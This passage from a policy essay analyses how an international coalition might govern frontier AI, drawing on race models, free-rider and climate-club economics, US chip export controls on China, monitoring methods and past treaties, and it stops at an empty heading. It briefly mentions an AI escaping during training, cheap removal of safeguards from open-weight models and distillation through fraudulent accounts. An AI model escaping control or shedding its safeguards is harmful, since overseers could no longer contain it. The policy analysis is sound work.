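Restraint could also backfire if it comes late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries, warns that some domestic rules slow the leader mostly late in development, so the follower can catch up when the technology is already highly capable.

### When the first to finish wins

The arithmetic above treats each power's level of caution as fixed, but competition may change that level. For example, a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to less cautious competitors (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which teams choose how careful to be.

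Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and decides how much safety to keep. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The less safety the winner kept, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

Each team's capability c falls at random between 0 and μ, and its safety s runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 − s. When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

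Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, or zero if μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity therefore increases the risk once μ is less than en. A team that gives up a little safety improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But its lack of safety can cause a disaster only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so it has less reason to be careful.

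Their formulas give these risks when μ is 2:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

The comparisons are useful, though the percentages aren't forecasts. Going from three teams to two at the same enmity lowers the risk in every column, which is a reason for allies to merge their projects. But if two of three moderately hostile teams merge and their enmity with the third doubles, the risk rises from 32% to 42% when everyone's capability is known. A coalition that exists to defeat an outsider could plausibly have this effect. Armstrong and colleagues would rather reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

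More teams can make the race safer, but only when capability matters a lot. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and they are less likely to win against many competitors.

Surprisingly, the race in this table is safer the less teams know, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. At an enmity of 1, the leader is completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the most it could gain by dropping every precaution. This supports Amodei's argument that a lead allows caution, but halving the enmity would halve the lead required for complete safety.

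Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that a race is safer when each competitor can quickly see that the other has stopped. In their model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop for good, and each step risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster.

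Trust matters too. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Inspections can reassure countries that a rival has stopped training, but they can be dangerous if they reveal that the rival is close in capability. Ideally, inspectors would confirm the halt without revealing how capable the rival's models were.

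In real AI development, unlike in the 2013 model, chips and money have a large influence on capability, developers can change their precautions as they go, and a system might escape during training, before anyone has won. The model's assumption of a single winner matters most for how many countries must join. If the first powerful AI ends the race, the danger depends only on how careful the winner is. A coalition far enough ahead could then protect the world without outsiders joining, provided it could also stop them from building something dangerous later. If development continues after the first success, an accident by any developer matters, however far behind that developer is.

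In Gan's model, developers compete for a prize that rewards speed, and each one poses a risk. The model assumes, rather than estimates, a 75% chance of catastrophe when three laboratories race. The chance is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. A common rule on how much computing power laboratories use for research would reduce the chance to 6%. Even without a rule, it would fall to 12% if arriving early no longer helped a laboratory win the prize. The prize isn't the only cause of the danger, because the chance would also fall to 33% if laboratories still competed for the prize but took full account of the risk from their own research.

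Governments might therefore reduce the danger quite a lot by sharing the gains from AI, even if they couldn't agree on a limit to how fast it is developed. Gan doesn't expect the White House accord to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't reduce the rewards of moving fast.

### Why large agreements lose members

An agreement that would benefit the world can still fail because each country would rather leave the burden to others. This is the free-rider problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies agreements that have to enforce themselves because no world government can enforce them. Such an agreement is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

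One of his examples has five identical countries. A country that acts bears a cost c of 4 and produces a benefit b of 3 for every country, including itself. Acting alone would leave it 1 worse off, so it does nothing. Members of an agreement jointly choose what is best for the group, so they act if there are at least two of them.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
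| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

If all five countries joined, each would get 11. But if one left, the other four would carry on and the deserter would get 12. A country would also gain by leaving a group of four or three. It would lose by leaving a group of two, because the remaining country would no longer act and the deserter would get 0 instead of 2. An outsider wouldn't join the pair either, because it would get 5 instead of 6. The stable agreement therefore has two members, and the five countries together get 22 out of a possible 55.

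In this version of the model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above c/b. If the cost rose to 14, c/b would be about 4.7 and all five countries would stay in, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that participation is highest when cooperation achieves the least.

A treaty could try to hold all five together by taking effect only if everyone joined, so that a member that left would lose its whole 11. But the other four could still get 8 each without it, so they would probably renegotiate, and the departing member would know that. The middle-power treaty's 20% threshold has a similar weakness if members would rather continue below it than abandon the treaty. Barrett suspects that the minimum membership rules in most treaties help countries coordinate but don't stop free riding.

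Only a few countries matter for frontier AI, which helps, because two countries can always sustain full cooperation in Barrett's model. Each knows that leaving would end it. This favours starting with the United States and China. But a country that leaves the agreement in his model only saves the cost of complying, whereas one that leaves an AI agreement might also gain a head start. If that head start were worth more than 2 in the example above, one of the two countries would leave even though the agreement would then collapse.

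For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of an AI agreement largely by how much defecting first would improve a country's chance of winning. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that an agreement lasts only while each country could still respond to a secret advance by the other.

Secrecy also undermines one of Barrett's more hopeful results, that a treaty strong enough to stop countries from leaving can also stop them from cheating. He reasons that the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider, which is true when every country can see what the others do. A secret training project could be more dangerous than open withdrawal, since the other members wouldn't know they had to react.

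The free-rider problem may also be smaller for AI, because a country that avoids an accident protects itself. In the opening example, a single power lowers its own risk of catastrophe by more than seven percentage points by becoming careful. A leader who believed those numbers might well take precautions without a treaty. In Barrett's terms, b would be larger than c, so the country would have no incentive to free-ride.

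Much therefore depends on how large leaders think the risk is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) compare racing with pacing, in which competitors hold back while safety research catches up. Two firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, so an agreement might move the firms from racing to pacing. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

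Governments would have to make this judgement without knowing the real risk. If either Washington or Beijing thought the danger was low while the other thought it was high, the less worried government would want to race, whatever the real risk. Uncertainty about a disaster doesn't necessarily bring countries together. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) finds that the threat of a climate tipping point strengthens free riding and shrinks the coalition. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result comes from a model with only two players, where each can see that its own restraint matters.

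### Making it costly to stay out

If outsiders do better than members, an obvious remedy is to make staying out more expensive. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes this for greenhouse gases. Members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A club works only if its members share something valuable, each gains more than it pays, punishing outsiders costs members fairly little, and no member wants to leave.

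Nordhaus's results without penalties are much like Barrett's. Ten identical countries would form five separate pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

He then calculates what the United States would do if all other rich countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton.

| Tariff on outsiders | US gain inside the club | US gain outside | Advantage of joining |
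|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

The United States benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it joins, so without a tariff it prefers to stay out and let them pay. The tariff makes it prefer to join, partly because staying out would hurt American exports and partly because members gain from the tariffs they charge the remaining outsiders.

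Nordhaus tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of 15 regions. No region joins without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff lets the club achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff achieves nearly all of them. But at $100, even a 10% tariff doesn't bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the world average carbon price is lower when the club demands $100 than when it demands $50, because so many countries refuse the stricter terms that few are left to impose the tariff. A coalition that insisted on a complete halt to frontier AI could have the same trouble, and might achieve more by starting with rules that more countries would accept.

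These results depend on the generous assumption that outsiders don't retaliate, and Nordhaus wants trade law changed to forbid them from doing so. They also depend on tariffs making the countries that impose them richer, up to a point. A ban on selling chips costs the seller money, so members of an AI club would be less eager to punish outsiders than members of his climate club.

Nordhaus warns that compensating the members that lose most can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three members share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division. Two of them could vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. An AI coalition that had to compensate South Korea for lost memory-chip sales would need a formula that members couldn't keep renegotiating.

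Penalties can work against a major power when a club's members have good reason to impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes how the United States put tariffs on foreign steel in 2002 and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But he was giving up protection for only one industry. A club trying to stop a superpower from racing to superintelligence would need very strong trade restrictions, which Barrett warns may lack credibility and legitimacy.

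Which countries the penalties bring in also matters. Canada joins in 88% of Nordhaus's 40 combinations with a tariff, the European Union in 83%, the United States in 70% and China in 63%. A climate club without China would still cut its members' emissions, but an AI club that attracted Canada and Europe and neither superpower would cover little of the world's frontier development, however many members it had. A superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might also ignore any tariff, just as it might ignore the middle powers' embargo.

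## Whether a coalition can watch and hold back the countries outside it

If a superpower is willing to endure tariffs and sanctions, a coalition needs another way to restrain it. The coalition could try to deny the superpower the means of building dangerous AI, and would have to detect it if that failed. The United States has been trying to deny China those means since October 2022, which gives four years of evidence on what denial can do to a large and capable outsider.

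### How denial works

The simplest control is on finished chips. American rules set a performance limit, and companies need a government licence to sell anything above it to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan even if it never enters the United States.

This would soon achieve little if China could make equally good chips itself. The United States and its allies therefore also restrict sales of the lithography machines that print the densest circuits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 history of the controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the policy. Controls on machines take years to have much effect, but they are hard to evade because an advanced lithography machine is about the size of a bus,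 while a chip can be smuggled in a suitcase.

A Chinese company can avoid both controls by renting chips in another country over the internet. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. It requires sellers to have a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the government's name for all AI.

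The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume for their draft treaty, that many chips would reach the treaty's limit on training runs in about 15 days, and could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in under seven weeks. The rule should make it much harder to rent a frontier-scale cluster, but it leaves room for training that the draft treaty would prohibit.

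Companies also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US government thinks buyers there may pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A coalition that relied on denying chips to outsiders would likewise have to choose between restricting supply to any friendly country that didn't enforce its rules and accepting that some chips would leak through it.

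The Cairo Review doubts the military case for cloud controls, since no government would let its armed forces process sensitive data in a foreign data centre. That is probably true of sensitive data, but a Chinese developer could still train a general-purpose model abroad and bring the finished model home.

### What the controls have done to China

American policy has been inconsistent. In April 2025 the government banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip with the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

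A US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the Chinese government was restricting the trade too. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Each buyer's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

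In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, citing two unnamed people. Those chips would have more than half the computing power that Chinese companies were known to own at the end of 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped, without explaining why.

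These two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 80,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025. Nvidia may not have counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high. Either way, Beijing has recently done as much as Washington to keep these chips out of mainland China.

China's own chipmakers have grown quickly. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Other Chinese firms filled some of the gap, as nine of the eleven that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

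Huawei is further behind Nvidia in computing power than chip counts suggest. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, find that Huawei's best chip for 2026 has half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a seventh that of Nvidia's current B300. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 6 million worldwide. With a quarter of the chips and a seventh of the performance per chip, Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

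Huawei plans to compensate by wiring 8,192 chips into a single system, while Nvidia connects 72 in a rack. But distant chips in such a large system exchange data more slowly. Huawei also hopes to stack circuits by 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do this two years earlier. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030 and don't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

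Smuggling is the least certain part of the record. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, about as many as in the reported Hong Kong stockpile. Smuggling is still a problem. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) mentions a current investigation of a firm over chips smuggled into China.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chips. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "several months" or more. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report by its chairman and the chairman of a select committee on China, argues that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cyber capabilities. Its main evidence is a September test by an American developer, in which an open-weight model from the Chinese company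 Zhipu built complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier.

A five-month delay is not very different from a six-month one, so the test doesn't show that China has caught up. It matters more that Anthropic withheld its model while Zhipu let anyone download a comparable one.

### Did the controls preserve a lead or speed up self-reliance?

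Supporters of the controls can point to China's shortage of computing power. China's chips are four years behind, largely because of limits on lithography. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued in 2025 that DeepSeek might be a closer competitor if it had all the computing power it wanted. The hardware figures support his argument. Chinese chips had passed half of the home market by July 2026, but Nvidia's still dominated the training of frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

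The Cairo Review argues that the controls are a mistake because they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese restrictions on critical minerals, and pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole supply chain at home. It also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips.

The sales figures also fit this account, since Huawei grew fastest while Nvidia's supplies were limited. Nobody knows how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls, because China already wanted its own chip industry before 2022. But Beijing later refused the H200s that Washington offered, even though Chinese companies wanted them, which shows that it sees depending on American supplies as a risk.

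Both accounts can be right. The controls have kept China short of computing power, but they have also given its chipmakers a protected market, which will help them end the shortage eventually. Withholding chips is therefore most useful to a coalition in the early years. Offering chips also becomes a somewhat weaker reward for joining, at least for a country that has already invested in making its own.

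### Capability that travels without chips

China's chips are about four years behind, but its models are only months behind, partly because Chinese developers have bought, rented and smuggled Nvidia chips rather than depend on Huawei. Developers can also gain capability without acquiring hardware, and export controls on chips do little to prevent that.

Open-weight models are the clearest example. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) describes them as having "no undo button", because people can copy the weights indefinitely once a developer has published them. Some users remove a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it for ordinary work. Licence terms don't prevent misuse either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

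Models now also move from China to the United States. The two House chairmen spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that Chinese models are spreading among startups and very large firms because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

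The chairmen want the United States to build its own alternative, and they treat Chinese influence inside American software as a threat in itself. Their finding on tracking matters even to readers who don't share that concern. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. If the US government can't easily tell which Chinese models its own companies run, a coalition of thirty countries would probably know even less.

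Open weights also undermine a coalition's safety tests. Amodei proposes a power to block dangerous models before release, but it would have no effect on Zhipu. According to the House committee, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Members could ban their own companies from using the model, but attackers would ignore the ban. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial firms. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

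Free Chinese models also weaken a coalition's leverage over countries that haven't chosen a side, because a country that can download a good model loses less if the coalition cuts it off. The US government's sudden limits on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made some governments wary of depending on American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Saif Khan, a former US Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result. But good Chinese models may not stay freely available. Some Chinese developers now ask large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models.

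Distillation also lets developers learn from a competitor's model without its weights, by training on its answers. The House committee cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. A company can make this harder by checking its customers and watching for unusual patterns of use, but it can't fully prevent distillation while it sells access to the public. Keeping the model internal would stop this kind of copying, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for the next model.

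Published research spreads more slowly, but it may matter more in the long run. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold each year and everyone could read about the improvements, a country with 1/25 of the leaders' current computing power could match today's best models in about three years, when training them would take 1/27 of the computation. The leaders could keep their lead, since they would have advanced too. But if today's best models are already dangerous in some respect, denying chips would only delay the spread of that danger.

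To slow the spread of methods, the MIRI draft treaty would forbid people in member countries from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. The ban would still apply to researchers who went abroad, and anyone who moved to a country outside the agreement to continue the work could face arrest. Members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, partly so that outsiders would have to offer more to hire them.

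These measures could work on the small number of people who know how to advance the frontier. But members would have to restrict what their own citizens publish and where they work, which many researchers in democracies would strongly resist. A coalition that only wanted to stay ahead of China could rely on ordinary company secrecy, even though it leaks more.

### What can be seen from outside

A coalition can collect some evidence about an outsider without its permission, but other evidence requires the outsider's cooperation. Scher and colleagues propose combining the two, so that each source helps check the others.

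| Method | Outsider's consent | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Not needed | Large data centres and their approximate size | Small sites, and what any chips are doing |
| Records of chip sales | Not needed for chips that members make | How many chips a country has bought | Smuggled chips and the outsider's own |
| Spying and informants | Not needed | Secret projects and intentions | Whatever nobody reports |
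| Chip register | Needed | Where the declared chips are and who owns them | Undeclared chips |
| Inspections | Needed | Whether a site matches its declaration and is training new models | Activity at other sites |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | Needed in practice | How chips are used between inspections | Chips without the feature, and tampering |
| Interviews and resident auditors | Needed | Research on better algorithms | Anything that staff hide |

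Large clusters are much easier to detect from outside than small ones. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes, and its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites use about as much power as 20 homes, and no satellite would pick them out.

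Observers can learn little about a data centre's work even when they can see the building. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and only someone with access to them can reliably tell which they are doing. The number of chips also does not show how good a developer's algorithms are, so a laboratory that found a much more efficient way to train would look the same from above.

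The existing estimates for China show how rough this evidence can be. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips differ by enough chips to build thirteen clusters of 100,000 H100s each. Such evidence is good enough to conclude that the United States is far ahead in computing power, but it would be nowhere near good enough to confirm that China had stopped training.

Monitoring would be much less uncertain if the country being watched consented to it. Under the MIRI draft, members register their large clusters and can demand an inspection at other sites on 24 hours' notice if they have credible grounds for suspicion. Inspectors interview researchers, and auditors inside selected organisations look for banned research. People who report violations get protection, and asylum if they need it. If a member refused an inspection, the refusal would at least warn the others.

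Inspection would be less intrusive if chips could record how they were used and report it in a form their owners couldn't alter. Inspectors would need fewer visits, and owners could do more permitted work without supervision. In 2025, Scher and colleagues listed such tamper-resistant mechanisms as something a coalition would still have to develop. They thought inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips at first.

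The American rule of November 2026 uses more traditional methods. It applies when a seller has "knowledge" of how a data centre will use the chips, and officials then decide whether to grant a licence. This can work reasonably well when companies are honest or afraid of penalties, but it is much weaker against a customer who lies. The rule would not cover a chip designed in China that used no American technology.

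### A coalition with America's allies but without China

Suppose the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union agreed on strict rules for frontier AI, and Taiwan followed them without formally joining. Together they would have nearly all of the world's advanced chip production. They could stop official chip sales to China, tighten the limits on renting chips, and refuse to supply or repair chip-making machines.

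China would still have the chips it already owns and those that Huawei makes. If all of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 were as powerful as its best chip, they would equal 750,000 H100s. A developer could use less than a seventh of that output, 100,000 H100-equivalents, to perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume. That is almost 900 times the level at which their draft bans training, and about 300 times the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3.

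This calculation overstates China's capacity to train models, because it ignores shortages of memory, the difficulty of making so many weak chips work together, and Chinese companies' need for chips to run existing models. Even if these problems cut the result by nine-tenths, it would still be some 90 times the draft's limit. Denial could therefore keep China behind the coalition, but couldn't keep it from training models that are too dangerous under the draft's terms.

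The coalition would probably notice a new Chinese data centre of that size, but it couldn't send inspectors in. It would have to guess from satellite images and spies' reports whether the site was training a new model. If China announced a pause, members would have no good way to confirm it. The MIRI team warns that some members might abandon their own limits and join the race if they suspected a secret project they couldn't stop. A strict halt would therefore be very hard to sustain.

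Less ambitious rules would be easier to sustain without China. Members could test their own models, protect them from theft and report accidents whatever China did. If they wanted only to stay ahead, the chip controls would help, as long as distillation and open publication didn't erase their lead. But controlling the chip supply would do little to stop cyberattacks that use open-weight models, so banks in Seoul, for example, would still need to fix their software.

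### With China inside and a small state outside

Suppose China joins and a small, wealthy state stays out. The coalition would include Huawei as well as Nvidia, so the outsider would have no major chip supplier left. The rules would also bind Zhipu and DeepSeek, and new Chinese open-weight models would have to meet the same standards as American ones. The most important change might be that inspectors could enter data centres in both superpowers, because each could then see whether the other was keeping its promises.

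A small state outside the coalition that bought 10,000 H100s before the agreement, for roughly $310 million, would need about 1,000 days to repeat a training run that took 100 days on 100,000 chips. Some of its chips would fail in that time, and it couldn't easily replace them. The coalition would know about most of the purchases from its own sales records. It could also watch the site and cut off the state's access to rented chips.

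Progress in algorithms could change this. If the computing power needed for training kept falling by two-thirds each year, the same run would take only about 110 days after two years. Progress would probably be slower if members enforced the ban on research, and the MIRI team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to overcome its disadvantage. But the team also warns that even a few researchers who moved there could help it a great deal. Limits on research would therefore matter at least as much here as limits on chips. They are also the hardest to verify, and a member that wanted to cheat could send its researchers to the small state.

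Pressure would be more credible against a small state than against China, since a small state depends on trade with at least one of the superpowers and usually both. The MIRI team compares this with the treatment of North Korea and Iran. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Although other countries have survived that, they would not survive even one failure to prevent superintelligence if the team is right about it. The team's draft therefore allows members to sabotage or destroy a project if sanctions fail.

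The coalition would have much less control over the misuse of existing models. Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a criminal group in the small state could keep using Zhipu's model for as long as its hardware lasted. China's membership would stop the release of more capable successors, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

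## What happened to earlier treaties that major powers stayed out of

Governments have often made treaties against a shared danger while one or more major powers refused to take part. Some of these treaties did most of what their founders wanted, and one has never taken effect. They can be compared by who stayed out, whether the outsiders could undo the members' work, what drew the outsiders in, and what the members achieved in the meantime.

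### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India refused to sign. In 1986 they accounted for only about 4% of consumption among twenty large users, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), but their demand was growing fast. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level.

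Members used penalties and payments to respond to countries that stayed out. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990) required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. They also had to consider restricting imports of goods made with the chemicals, such as electronics. But they could exempt a non-party that kept to the treaty's limits and reported its figures.

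The threat seems to have worked on South Korea. Its factories made 36% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% a year later, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the switch to cost much more than any aid it would receive. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe, and the country couldn't afford to lose those customers.

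Money mattered more for China and India. A spokesman for China's environment agency admitted that Chinese people would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said China would keep making the chemicals because the call for modernisation was irresistible. Scher and colleagues expect governments to accept an AI treaty once they understand the danger, but China's response is a fairly clear case where understanding wasn't enough. Both countries joined after the treaty's members agreed to pay for the transition and share substitute technology. India had particularly feared depending on chemicals it couldn't make, much as China's government now worries about depending on Nvidia.

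Between 1986 and 1994 the European Union cut its consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 303,000 tons, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. China, which had ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol, increased its consumption by 44,000 tons, and India by less than 5,000. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

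The original rules would have been too weak. They only required members to halve CFC use by 1998, and researchers whose work the OECD cites estimated that skin cancer rates would still have doubled by 2100, compared with quadrupling without a treaty. Under the stricter rules of 1992, the researchers expected a peak increase of about 10%. Members could tighten existing limits without every parliament ratifying them again, because a new schedule bound all members six months after a meeting adopted it.

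Industry had argued that CFCs had no affordable substitutes. In 1986 the American producer DuPont announced that, with the right incentives, it could sell alternatives in volume within five years. Companies then replaced CFCs faster and more cheaply than most people had expected. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* reports that some large American firms already held patents on the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in the treaty's trade restrictions.

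The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a coalition with most of the world's production can get other countries to join. It is much weaker evidence for starting without a superpower, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community had all ratified the treaty before it took effect.

### Greenhouse gases

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. China and India joined, but as developing countries they had no emission limits. The treaty therefore did not restrict the two largest emitters, the United States and China, and its members had not agreed on any trade penalties against countries that stayed out.

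The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were roughly 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990, and China accounted for more than half of the increase. The Kyoto Protocol members with targets met them as a group, partly because Soviet-era industry collapsed and the 2008 recession reduced emissions. Their cuts were much smaller than the growth in emissions elsewhere.

Nothing persuaded the United States to join the Kyoto Protocol, and its absence made it harder to keep other countries in. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target and the United States, its main trading partner, had no target. Japan and Russia refused new targets for the treaty's second period. The treaty's most lasting result was probably the European Union's carbon market, which European governments set up partly to meet their Kyoto targets and still use.

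### Nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. France and China refused to join this Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both were still developing their arsenals and thought the treaty would preserve the lead of countries that had finished most of their testing. China exploded its first bomb a year later.

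France and China continued to spread radioactive fallout, but far less than the three members had. The members had carried out more than 400 atmospheric tests by 1963, while France and China carried out fewer than 70 between them afterwards. France moved its tests underground by 1975, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980. Neither country ever joined the treaty, but both ended up following its main rule.

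The members gave up rather little in return. They could still test underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. They had left out underground tests largely because they couldn't agree on inspections, and distant instruments couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. An AI treaty that likewise covered only what rivals can see from outside might limit very large data centres and publicly released models, but it would miss automated research inside a laboratory, which may be the most dangerous activity.

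### The spread of nuclear weapons

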